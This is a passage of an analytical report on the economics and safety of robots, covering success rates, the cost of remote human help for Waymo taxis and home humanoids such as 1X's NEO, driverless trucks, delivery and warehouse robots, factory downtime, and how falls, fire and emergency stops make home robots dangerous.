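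A household would need a robot to succeed almost as often in an unfamiliar room as it does at a workbench. Suppose it does three chores a day. At Figure's 56 per cent success rate, it fails more than once a day, and somebody has to check every room. At 99 per cent it fails about once a month, and at 99.9 per cent about once a year. Cutting the failure rate from 44 per cent to below 1 per cent takes six halvings. Physical Intelligence roughly halved the failure rate on some hard tasks by letting the robot practise, so six halvings are conceivable within a few years. But later halvings usually take more work than early ones, because developers fix the easy faults first.

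Even a 99 per cent success rate would be too low for chores in which a failure does harm. A household could tolerate a robot that leaves a toy on the floor once a month, but not one that leaves the hob on that often. Robots will therefore probably start by handling socks, towels and toys unattended, and use the cooker unattended much later.

Forecasts of when robots will work in homes deserve little trust. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised one in every household by 2020. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that progress has been faster than he expected, but he won't estimate when systems like π0.7 will be ready for use. Salvador (2026)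 notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure itself says it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics.

A company can sell a robot before all six halvings have happened, because it can pay a person to watch through the robot's cameras and take over when it gets stuck.

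## How much remote human help the machines need, and what it costs

Driverless taxis mostly get remote assistance, in which a person advises the machine from a distance, while home robots still depend heavily on teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine directly. This difference largely determines how many machines one worker can serve, and therefore what the help costs.

### A blocked lane and a dishwasher

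When something blocks its lane, a Waymo can send a query to a pool of remote assistants. The signal takes about 0.15 seconds to reach an assistant in the United States and 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad. The assistant then suggests a path around the obstacle. Replies arrive within seconds on average, but the car has usually solved the problem by then.

The car can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The assistant suggested merging back into the road, and the car did so. The assistant then returned to the pool to wait for a query from another car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described this process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Markey published the letter in one file with other companies' replies,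 including Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

A session with NEO, 1X's household humanoid, takes far more of the worker's time. The owner chooses a chore and a time in an app. When the session starts, the robot's ears light up blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset sees the room through the robot's cameras and moves its arms.

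Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025 with a human operator controlling it. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). It nearly fell over as it closed the dishwasher, then took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to Stern's account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Most people could do all three chores in a minute or two, but the operator needed at least eight and couldn't help any other robot during that time.

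### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or dirty to suggesting a path. The 70 include a more experienced team, all in the United States, that deals with crashes, the police and towing.

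That is about 43 cars per assistant, but many of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet was driving four million miles a week. If we assume an average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant.

The assistants cost Waymo very little per ride. Keeping seventy of them on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Over 400,000 paid rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, including waiting time. If an assistant costs $25 an hour (an illustrative figure, probably too high for the Philippines), that is about 73 cents a ride. Waymo also employs cleaners, mechanics and other staff, who outnumber the assistants.

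Cruise seems to have needed more help. In November 2023, after the company had stopped its driverless service, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars had received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The New York Times had reported 1.5 workers per car, but that figure covered the whole operations staff. Cruise's ratio is not much worse than Waymo's 23 moving cars per assistant, so Waymo's lead may be smaller than the figure of 43 suggests. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

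If cars need help 2 per cent of the time, one assistant could serve at most 50 of them, and fewer in practice because requests sometimes arrive together. Suppose 40 cars share one assistant, who is therefore busy 80 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random, about four in five have to wait. When 70 assistants share 2,800 cars, each assistant is just as busy, but only about one request in twenty has to wait, because somebody is usually free. This favours large fleets with one central pool of staff.

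The calculation fails when many cars request help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at the affected junctions that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their remote staff step in to help their driverless vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen materially, but argued that the raw number means little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. Waymo could address that objection by publishing the number of requests that a person answered.

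The companies also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly said the bus's signals weren't active. The doubt is reasonable, because a car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but it is much harder for it to check the answer to a question its software was already unsure about. Markey's office also wonders whether the assistant held an American driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one. That point is weaker because this assistant was in Michigan.

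Remote assistance sometimes becomes, or comes close to, remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a car stuck in a bad place and move it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

### What NEO did unaided, and who has one

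1X launched its home robot NEO on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that the robot would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores it didn't know, owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

In Stern's test, NEO did nothing unaided, not even fetching the bottle. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes another early test, by the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, in which the robot lost its balance and failed to pick an object up off the floor, and a person had to finish the tasks. The operators can't do everything a cleaner would, because 1X keeps the robot away from anything heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with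 Chores*.

Those tests are now a year old, and NEO has probably improved. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that it said let the robot produce its own actions in cluttered, changing rooms. In July, when 1X showed NEO's new hands, Vargas (2026) still thought the robot needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores (*Home robots can already walk*). Outside testers haven't published success rates for NEO, so nobody can compare it with the robot that Figure tried in thirty rented homes.

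Customers have waited longer than many expected for 1X's NEO robot. They booked 10,000 in five days, a year's production. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) said that some buyers would get their robots in 2026 and others later. The robots then leaving the factory went first to the company's own staff, for development and testing in homes. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming", though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised to have it in homes before the end of the year.

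Koetsier was writing about a video in which a spare, bodiless NEO head picks a film and plays it on a television. 1X employees have started using such heads to control their homes. This is a real use for the robot's AI, but it doesn't require hands, and a smart speaker costs far less than the $20,000 robot.

### Two robots for $30 an hour

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends its robots to clean homes for $30 an hour, in visits of one to three hours, according to Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. The service is a pilot for selected applicants in the Bay Area and, the company says, Los Angeles. Tau usually sends two robots. A person in a central office operates each one and decides when to let it work by itself.

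Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, says that today's AI can't fully control a humanoid. He thinks vacuuming already works well and wiping a counter is "pretty doable". Goldberg, who has spent 40 years in robotics, told ABC7 that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

At $30 an hour, Tau probably loses money on every visit. That revenue covers two operators, so each brings in $15 an hour, while San Francisco's minimum wage is over $19. Tau also has to pay for the robots and the van. It could stop losing money by hiring operators where wages are lower, or if the robots worked alone long enough for one person to run both. For now, the low price looks like a way to get into homes and collect data. If each operator costs $25 an hour, Tau would spend $50 on the two, recover $30 from the customer, and get two robot-hours of recordings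 for the remaining $20, before other costs.

The low price isn't necessarily a bargain for the customer either. If each robot works at a quarter of a person's speed, which is roughly what Stern's timings suggest for NEO, two robots do half an hour's work in an hour, and the customer pays $60 for what a human cleaner would do in one hour. Koch says many of the first customers had seldom or never employed a cleaner, so the robots may be expanding the market more than replacing human cleaners.

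Tau's price is still a useful comparison for NEO. A year's subscription to NEO costs $5,988, which would buy about 200 hours of Tau's service, or just under four hours a week, usually with two robots. The subscription would be the better deal only if a household got more work than that from its NEO.

### When one worker serves many machines

1X's $499 monthly subscription wouldn't pay for much teleoperation. At $25 an hour, it would cover 20 hours of an operator's time a month, or about 40 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. If all 10,000 NEOs needed an operator for an hour a day, 1X would have to staff 1,250 eight-hour shifts a day. Waymo needs 210 such shifts to fill its 70 posts around the clock, and its assistants support about 57,000 rides a day. Many NEO owners would also want their chores done at similar times, such as while they were at work, so 1X would need extra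 staff for those hours.

The cost of an hour's use has two main parts:

cost per hour = *C*/*H* + *W*/*n*,

where *C* is the yearly cost of the machine, *H* the hours it works in a year, *W* the hourly cost of a worker, and *n* the number of machines that one worker serves. Suppose the worker costs $25 an hour and both machines last five years. The household robot costs $20,000 and works an hour a day. The taxi costs $150,000 and works 12 hours a day. (Apart from NEO's price, these inputs are illustrative, and they leave out energy, repairs and insurance.)

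| Machines per worker | Worker | Household robot and worker | Taxi and worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $35.96 | $31.85 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $23.46 | $19.35 |
| 10 | $2.50 | $13.46 | $9.35 |
| 40 | $0.63 | $11.58 | $7.47 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few robots added per worker. Going from one robot per worker to two saves $12.50 an hour, while going from ten to forty saves less than $2. Remote help for a home robot can therefore become cheap before the robot is as independent as a Waymo. For one person to serve ten robots, each would have to work alone at least 90 per cent of the time, and somewhat more in practice, because several will sometimes need help at once.

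After that, the main cost comes from the machine sitting idle. The robot costs $10.96 for each hour it works, even without a worker, while the taxi costs $6.85, even though it costs seven and a half times as much to buy. If the robot worked six hours a day, it would cost less than $2 an hour. This is a good reason for Tau to drive its robots from house to house, though the van and the travelling time use up part of the saving.

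### A stranger's view of the kitchen

Teleoperation also reduces privacy, since early NEO owners must accept that an employee may see them and their homes. 1X says operators connect only with the owner's permission. According to The Robot Report, owners can also mark rooms as off limits and have people's faces blurred. These protections are sensible, but they depend on the company's software working and on nobody breaking into it. An intruder could control the robot's arms as well as see through its camera.

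People already let cleaners and electricians into their homes, but these workers don't normally record their visits, as 1X wants to. DroneXL reports that Børnich told Stern 1X needs data from its customers to improve the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that the company says it doesn't sell the data and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. If most owners opted out, teleoperation would lose much of its purpose.

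### Paying for training, or moving the work

1X presents its remote operators as a temporary measure. They are meant to get chores done now while producing recordings that train the robot to do the same chores alone later. Tesla's customers similarly paid for its driving data by buying its cars, but those cars were useful from the start.

1X is asking customers to pay for abilities that NEO doesn't yet have, as the technology blog Daring Fireball says. But the blog goes too far in calling NEO a scam and predicting that it will never reach any practical degree of autonomy. 1X has been open about its operators, and robots from other companies have since done chores unaided in homes that were new to them.

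An opinion piece in The Robot Report advises 1X to sell the remote labour itself as the product. Workers could clean homes, hotels and care facilities from miles away by operating the robots. This could be profitable even if the robots always needed operators. If an operator abroad cost $5 an hour (again illustrative), an hour of NEO's work would cost about $16 with one operator per robot. The company would then have less reason to spend billions on replacing the operator.

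Distance makes it harder to control a robot's hands remotely than to give a car advice. Waymo's median delay to its overseas centres is a quarter of a second each way, which hardly matters when the car is waiting for a suggestion. With the same delay, an operator would see a glass begin to slip a quarter of a second late, and the command to grip harder would take another quarter of a second to arrive. By then a falling glass would have dropped more than a metre. Software on the robot could catch the slip, as 1X says its new hands can, but the robot would then be doing part of the job without the operator.

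For driverless cars, remote help has become a minor expense, which supports the idea that it can be a bridge to autonomy. The evidence from homes is much weaker. Neither 1X nor Tau publishes how many minutes of human control each hour of robot work requires. A steady fall in that number would be the best sign that the recordings are teaching the robots to work on their own. Even then, a robot that works an hour a day would be expensive to own, so robots make more economic sense in workplaces that can keep them busy for a whole shift.

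## Trucks, warehouses, delivery robots and factories: where the methods have been tried

Road freight can keep a machine busy for much of the day. Aurora, an American driverless-truck company, says each of its trucks is driving at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year, over twice as much as a conventional truck (Nordqvist, 2026, *Driverless trucks move beyond trials*). That is about 615 miles a day, or roughly ten hours at 60 miles an hour. American rules generally let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten off, and also set weekly limits, so a conventional truck would normally need two drivers to keep up. The extra miles spread the cost of the truck over more work, as longer working hours would for a household robot.

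Trucks are the closest test of whether methods from driverless cars carry over, because a truck does the same task as a car but is much heavier. Delivery robots and warehouse vehicles have less in common with driverless cars, and machines that pick things up have the least.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, once led Google's driverless-car project. Aurora (2026) says it designs one driving system for both trucks and taxis. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, the roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) says the company followed the "Waymo playbook" by tackling the big problem directly, building a fairly traditional system and making it robust with several kinds of sensor and layers of backup.

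Even the short step from driverless cars to driverless trucks took a long time. Waymo and Uber both started truck projects and dropped them, and several start-ups closed. Waymo's exit is weak evidence of technical trouble, since it wanted to concentrate on taxis. Aurora, founded in 2017, began commercial driverless deliveries in 2025.

One reason is weight. A fully loaded American truck can weigh 36 tonnes. At 65 miles an hour it has about 15 million joules of kinetic energy, over a hundred times as much as a two-tonne car at 25 miles an hour, so it needs far more room to stop. Paxton points out that a stopped truck is also dangerous, because it can block several lanes or hide the road from other drivers. A human driver would climb down and put warning triangles behind the trailer. That is a manipulation task, but the Department of Transportation recently removed the need for it by allowing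 flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*. Fong adds that trucks have to cross state lines and follow different rules in different states, whereas Waymo could start in one permissive state.

By June 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 driverless miles, and the company reported no collisions that it attributed to its driving system. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Large trucks in America have roughly half a million police-reported crashes a year over about 330 billion miles, or about 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, a human-driven truck would have a slightly better than even chance of covering 440,000 miles without a crash. Aurora's claim also leaves out crashes that the company attributes to others, which Waymo's figures include.

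Some of the trucks also carried an observer. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) presents its second-generation trucks as the ones that would no longer need the observer a partner had requested. The record could soon become much more informative, because Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. At its current rate per truck, they would cover half a million miles every four days.

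Fong thinks better sensors have largely overcome the fear of a disastrous failure, but also thinks truck companies are wrong to treat safety as purely technical, because it depends on regulation and public investment too. The second point is stronger, because Waymo's cars had excellent sensors and still drove into closed freeway lanes. A truck making the same mistake would do far more damage.

Kodiak, one of Aurora's rivals, put highway driving on hold to do an easier job first. At the end of June its technology was driving 35 trucks that haul sand for wells for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak now plans to return to the highway by the end of the year, between Dallas and Houston. The first driverless stretch would cover 219 miles for IKEA, for which Kodiak has already driven 750,000 autonomous miles with an observer aboard.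 In September it said its safety case for long-haul driving was 93 per cent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures how much of the safety argument Kodiak has finished, so it is weak evidence of how safe the truck is.

Kodiak's progress fits the bounded-task view, while Aurora's fits the view that driving methods carry over. In August, both companies received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

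### Delivery robots on the pavement

Starship, founded in 2014, had more than 2,700 delivery robots and had completed nine million deliveries by October 2025. Serve Robotics, a spin-off from Uber, passed 2,000 robots in December 2025. These robots use many of the same methods as driverless cars. They detect obstacles, predict where people will walk, and call a remote worker when they get stuck. Restaurant staff put the food in and the customer takes it out, so the robot never has to handle it.

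A collision with a delivery robot is usually much less serious than one with a car. A loaded robot weighing 45 kilograms and moving at 4 miles an hour has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, less than a thousandth of a car's at 25 miles an hour. This helps explain how start-ups could put thousands of them on pavements while Waymo was still expanding one city at a time.

Pavements have fewer clear rules than roads, and some of the people on them can't easily step aside. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a Starship robot stopped on a kerb ramp while Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing the street. She couldn't get onto the pavement and was briefly stuck in the road. The robot hit nobody, but it put her in danger by standing still. In September 2025, a Serve robot and a man on a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots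 are exactly what you'd think*, complains that the robots too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

Delivery robots can make the same mistake together, as Waymo's cars do. On 31 August 2026 a group of robots from Coco, another delivery company, blocked a pavement in Chicago. Coco apologised and blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

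These incidents are not enough to calculate a rate, and the federal crash-reporting system for driverless cars doesn't cover pavement robots. Few injuries have been widely reported in nine million deliveries, which suggests that the robots seldom hurt anyone badly, but almost nothing can be inferred from this about how often people have to step into the road to get past one.

### Warehouse vehicles and floor scrubbers

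Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by July 2025. The best-known type is a squat vehicle that slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the goods. The vehicles navigate by reading markers on the floor, in an area people normally stay out of. In 2025 Amazon introduced an AI model to direct this traffic and said it would cut the robots' travel time by 10 per cent.

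Amazon's enormous fleet of warehouse robots is a weak example of transfer from driverless cars. The design came from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva started in 2003, before any vehicle had finished DARPA's desert course. Its engineers didn't need to solve the hardest problems of driving, because they could put markers on the floor and keep people out. Proteus, a robot Amazon announced in 2022, is a better example because it uses sensors to move among workers.

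Research on injuries in these warehouses shows why counting collisions isn't enough. In 2020 Will Evans, a journalist at the investigative outlet Reveal, used Amazon's internal records to show that serious injuries were about 50 per cent more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. The management researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran later found that robots were associated with about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones. Both findings could be right, because Reveal counted injuries as serious even if they only put a worker on lighter duties.

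This is probably because the vehicles take over the walking and carrying, while workers stand in one place and repeat the same reaching movements faster. A robot can therefore contribute to an injury without touching anyone. A household robot might cause a milder version of this problem if it left its owner with all the awkward bending and lifting it couldn't do.

Commercial floor scrubbers have also spread widely. Suppliers sold more than 25,000 professional cleaning robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Walmart announced in 2019 that it would put 1,500 scrubbers running Brain Corp software in its shops. A worker drives the scrubber round the shop once, and it then repeats the route alone, steering round obstacles. This is a much easier way to set operating limits than Waymo's, because the scrubber only has to clean a route that a person has already shown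 to be suitable.

By 2022 almost 600 scrubbers at Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of warehouse shops, also carried a tower of cameras that checked the shelves for missing stock. This is a successful example of adding a related task to a working robot, as Goldberg recommends. The new task only involved looking, however, and Roborock had much less success when it tried to make its vacuum cleaner pick things up.

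### Machines that pick things up

Commercial robots handle goods well in some places. Ambi's parcel sorters can handle many different parcels, partly because every parcel arrives at the same machine and leaves in one of a known set of directions.

In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot arm that puts goods into crowded fabric bins and takes them out. Its force sensors measure how hard it is pushing against the items already in the bin, which a camera often can't see. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses, with people helping with the rest. This gives some support to Brooks's argument about touch. It also shows that a robot can handle varied objects if the bin stays in the same place and people deal with the difficult items.

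Humanoid robots have had narrower jobs. By November 2025, Agility's Digit had moved 100,000 totes (plastic boxes for warehouse goods) at a site in Georgia. An Ambi machine working at its average speed would sort that many parcels in about eight days. The tasks aren't equivalent, since Digit has to walk and lift heavier loads, but the comparison gives an idea of how small the deployment was.

Figure's humanoid spent much of 2025 at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture for welding. Figure said it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, an average of about 72 an hour. Its target when busy was three parts every 84 seconds, or nearly 130 an hour. Some of the gap may be time spent waiting for the line.

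These cases suggest that robots can already move around in many kinds of places, including streets, pavements and busy shops, but that robots handling goods commercially mostly work where the company using them has fixed the layout and the task. The objects they handle can still vary a good deal. Better software may change this, as recent trials in unfamiliar homes suggest, but it has not yet done so in commercial use.

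### Why stopping costs more in a factory

When a driverless car pulls over to wait for help, it usually delays one passenger while other traffic carries on. A truck on a freeway is an exception. On a production line, each station supplies the next, so one stopped robot can halt the others.

Bouchard gives the example of a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time but causes a 20-minute interruption whenever it fails. If its task takes one minute, it makes 60 attempts in an hour of work and fails 0.6 times on average, which adds 12 minutes of interruptions. It needs 72 minutes to do an hour's work, so it is productive only 83 per cent of the time.

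More generally, if a task takes *t* minutes, succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs *R* minutes, the share of time spent working is

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *p*)*R*).

| Success rate | Working time with 20-minute stops | Working time with 2-minute stops |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

Making recovery ten times faster saves as much time as making failures ten times rarer, and it may be much easier. At about 500 parcels an hour, three drops an hour would give Ambi's machines a success rate of 99.4 per cent, not much better than that of Bouchard's robot. But if a worker can clear each drop in 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), the machines lose only a minute and a half each hour.

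The loss grows quickly when several robots depend on each other. If ten of Bouchard's robots work in a row and any failure stops all of them, the line loses two minutes for every minute it works, so it runs only a third of the time. Factories reduce this loss by keeping finished parts between stations. If the next station takes one minute per part, five parts would keep it going for five minutes, which covers a short stop but only a quarter of a 20-minute one.

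This makes Figure's factory targets harder to meet than they sound. The company wanted its robot to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly in each shift, with no human interventions. At exactly 99 per cent, the robot would misplace about 13 of the nearly 1,300 parts it handled in ten hours at full speed. If each mistake stopped the line for 20 minutes, the factory would lose more than four hours. Bouchard is right that factories should care about recovery time and the number of interventions as well as the success rate.

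Delays matter less in homes. A robot that takes 20 minutes to recover while folding laundry may annoy nobody, especially if its owner is out. A robot can recognise objects and stay out of people's way more easily in a factory, but being slow or getting stuck causes more trouble there. A robot too unreliable for BMW could still be useful at home, provided its failures are harmless and it can recover without its owner's help.

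### From delivering food to packing it

Robot.com, a San Francisco company formerly called Kiwibot, has moved from small delivery robots to humanoids. In June 2026 it launched R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that packs orders, loads boxes and prepares workstations in kitchens and warehouses (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*). R-noid runs on a model from Physical Intelligence, whose robots tidied unfamiliar homes.

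Some of Kiwibot's experience should still be useful. The company had run wheeled robots among pedestrians, repaired them and dealt with the businesses that used them. It also knew a lot about guiding robots remotely, since its early delivery robots depended on workers in Colombia who sent them directions every few seconds. R-noid could get similar help when it gets stuck.

Kiwibot's recordings would be much less useful for packing orders because, like a robot vacuum cleaner's, they contain no examples of grasping, so the company got its handling model from a specialist. This supports the distinction between a development process that carries over and components that don't. It is also good news for robotics, because a company with no experience with manipulation could enter the business without first training its own model.

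It is too early to say whether the robot works well, because Robot.com had deployed fewer than 40 of them with about a dozen customers. The best evidence would be how many orders each robot packs in a shift and how often a person has to help. Frequent help would mean that Robot.com had mainly transferred its skill at remote labour.

### Does the road to the home run through work?

Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* argues that companies should put humanoids in workplaces before homes. It lists capability, cost and safety as the obstacles to selling them to households now. Agility expects work in factories and warehouses to reduce all three. Businesses will pay for simple, repetitive jobs such as moving totes and loading pallets. The robots collect data, and making more of them lowers the price, which Agility thinks must be no higher than that of a family car. Meanwhile, barriers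 can keep people away from robots that still fall over. Agility names the carmaker Toyota and the parts maker Schaeffler among its customers.

The argument favors a company that already sells to factories, but its economic part is convincing, because an expensive robot would stand idle at home for most of the day. Agility can also learn how often motors and joints break. At BMW, Figure found that the forearm failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

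The case for transferring skills is weaker, partly because Agility itself describes the home as one of the most chaotic places a robot can work and says robots need data specific to each action. If they do, Digit won't learn to fold a shirt by moving another million totes. Agility also expects lighter, smaller and more dexterous robots to be used alongside its industrial ones, for places such as homes. A different body would make some of the factory data less useful, and many of the savings from mass production might not apply to its parts.

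Figure, which worked at BMW before trying its robots in thirty rented homes, offers a small test of whether factory work helps in homes. The large improvement in those homes came from training on videos of people. Physical Intelligence's results are more favourable to Agility, because its home robot did much worse without training data from other robots. The difference is probably due to the variety of the data. Recordings of many robots doing many things can help a robot work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but after the first few thousand recordings of one robot repeating the same lift, more of them add little.

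Workplaces could prepare robots for homes by gradually giving them a wider range of jobs. But a factory owner who has found one profitable task for a robot will usually want to keep it on that task. Hotels, restaurant kitchens and care homes may be better training grounds than car factories, because they have beds to make, dishes to clear and people walking about, as well as enough work to keep a robot busy all day.

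Agility is also right that a robot's workplace safety record isn't enough to show that it would be safe in a home. A robot that falls in a living room might land on a child, whereas a fall inside a fenced work cell may damage only the robot.

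## How a household robot could be shown to be safe

The danger from a falling robot depends largely on energy. A moving robot has kinetic energy ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A robot that topples releases potential energy *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops.

| Machine | Assumptions | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner bumping into someone | 4 kg at 0.3 metres a second | 0.2 joules |
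| Humanoid falling from standing | 30 kg, centre of mass drops 0.8 metres | About 240 joules |
| Car | 2 tonnes at 30 miles an hour | About 180,000 joules |

The humanoid has less than a seven-hundredth of the car's energy, but more than a thousand times the vacuum cleaner's. A 12-kilogram microwave oven would have about as much energy as the humanoid after falling two metres. Someone standing beside the robot would absorb only part of that energy, and the floor would absorb the rest. A toddler sitting on the floor could absorb more of it.

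### Light bodies, soft bodies and wheels

Brooks advises staying three metres away from full-size walking robots, partly because of their motors. Today's humanoids balance by pumping energy into their legs whenever they start to tip. If that works, the legs push against the ground and release the energy within a few hundred milliseconds. But if the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely and hit whatever is nearby, so the 240 joules may be an underestimate.

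Brooks argues against expecting full-size humanoids to be safe soon just because people often feel safe standing next to half-size ones. His reason is that doubling every length of a robot multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by eight, so moving it in the same way takes eight times as much energy. In a fall, the energy is sixteen times as much, because the larger robot also falls twice as far. A half-size copy of the 30-kilogram humanoid would weigh less than 4 kilograms and release only 15 joules in a fall.

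The scaling argument depends on the big robot being an enlarged copy of the small one. Designers can avoid some of the problem by using lighter parts. 1X's NEO is close to adult height but weighs about 30 kilograms, while many humanoids of similar height weigh twice as much.

NEO also has a soft covering. Padding reduces the average force of an impact by increasing the stopping distance, since that force equals the energy divided by the distance. Absorbing 240 joules over one centimetre takes an average force of 24,000 newtons. Over five centimetres it takes 4,800 newtons, which is still the weight of almost half a tonne. A real fall would usually put much less force than this on a person, but padding alone can't make the fall harmless to a small child.

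A wheeled base is a simpler solution. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled robots, calls them inherently safer than a machine that can fall on someone if it loses power. This applies only to a wide base with several wheels, since a robot that balances on two wheels can fall too. The home robots of Physical Intelligence and GigaAI have wheels. They can't climb stairs, but a robot in a single-storey flat rarely needs to, so the case for legs there is weak.

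Makers of walking robots think they can solve the problem. In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone apparently from Agility Robotics said 24 months was a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could safely leave its fenced cell in a factory. Brooks, who had once been too close to one of Agility's robots when it fell, advised readers not to expect it soon. Even if the estimate is right, it applies to workplaces with trained adults, who are easier to protect than a toddler who runs up to hug the robot.

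Energy is also a poor measure of some injuries. A robot's hand and a knife that together weigh a kilogram and move at one metre a second have half a joule of kinetic energy, little more than the vacuum cleaner, but could cut someone badly. A hand that closes slowly on a child's finger has almost no kinetic energy but could still injure it. A home robot therefore needs limits on force and pressure as well as speed, and stricter ones when it is carrying something sharp or hot.

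### When switching off is dangerous

For older robots, shutting down at preset limits was often enough, because engineers could predict most of the risks. Alexander Robey, a robot-safety researcher, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that robots run by AI need several layers of protection instead. One reason is that stopping can sometimes be the most dangerous thing a home robot could do.

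| What the robot is doing | If its motors lose power | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | It stops within a few centimetres | The same |
| Walking on two legs | It falls | Crouch or sit, then switch off |
| Holding a hot pan | It may drop the pan | Put the pan on a heatproof surface, away from people |
| Lifting a person | It may drop them | Lower them onto a bed or chair |

Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails would stop the arms from going limp. But a robot that freezes while holding a pan of boiling water over a child is not safe either, and locked knees don't help a robot that is in the middle of a step. In a hand with low gearing, like NEO's, the low friction that lets the hand feel a gentle push would probably also let its grip open when the motors lost power, unless a brake or spring held the fingers closed.

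The safer fallbacks in the table are themselves small tasks. To put down a pan, the robot has to find a clear surface and reach it, perhaps with the same cameras or arm that just failed. A driverless car has a similar difficulty pulling over, but it can usually stop in its lane if it must. A falling robot has a second or two at most to react.

An emergency button raises the same problem. Koopman rode in a robotaxi and later discovered that its big red button was only an input to the main driving computer, so a crash of that computer could have disabled the button too. He says he would not have got in if he had known. The usual remedy is to wire the button directly to the power supply, but cutting the power to a two-legged robot would make it fall. A home humanoid probably needs a separate, much simpler computer, with its own backup battery, to lower it to the floor without relying on the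 software that does the chores, though even this won't work if the fault is in a knee.

### Fire, medicines and bad instructions

A robot that is too light and slow to bruise anyone could still burn down the house. It might put a tea towel on a hot hob, or its battery could catch fire. An 800 watt-hour battery (an illustrative size for a humanoid) stores about 2.9 million joules, sixteen times the kinetic energy of the car in the table.

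A robot that handles medicines can kill someone even if it makes every movement correctly. If it brought the wrong pills without touching anyone too hard, its force sensors would detect nothing wrong. It could also do harm while tidying, for example by moving tablets from a high shelf to a low drawer that a child can reach.

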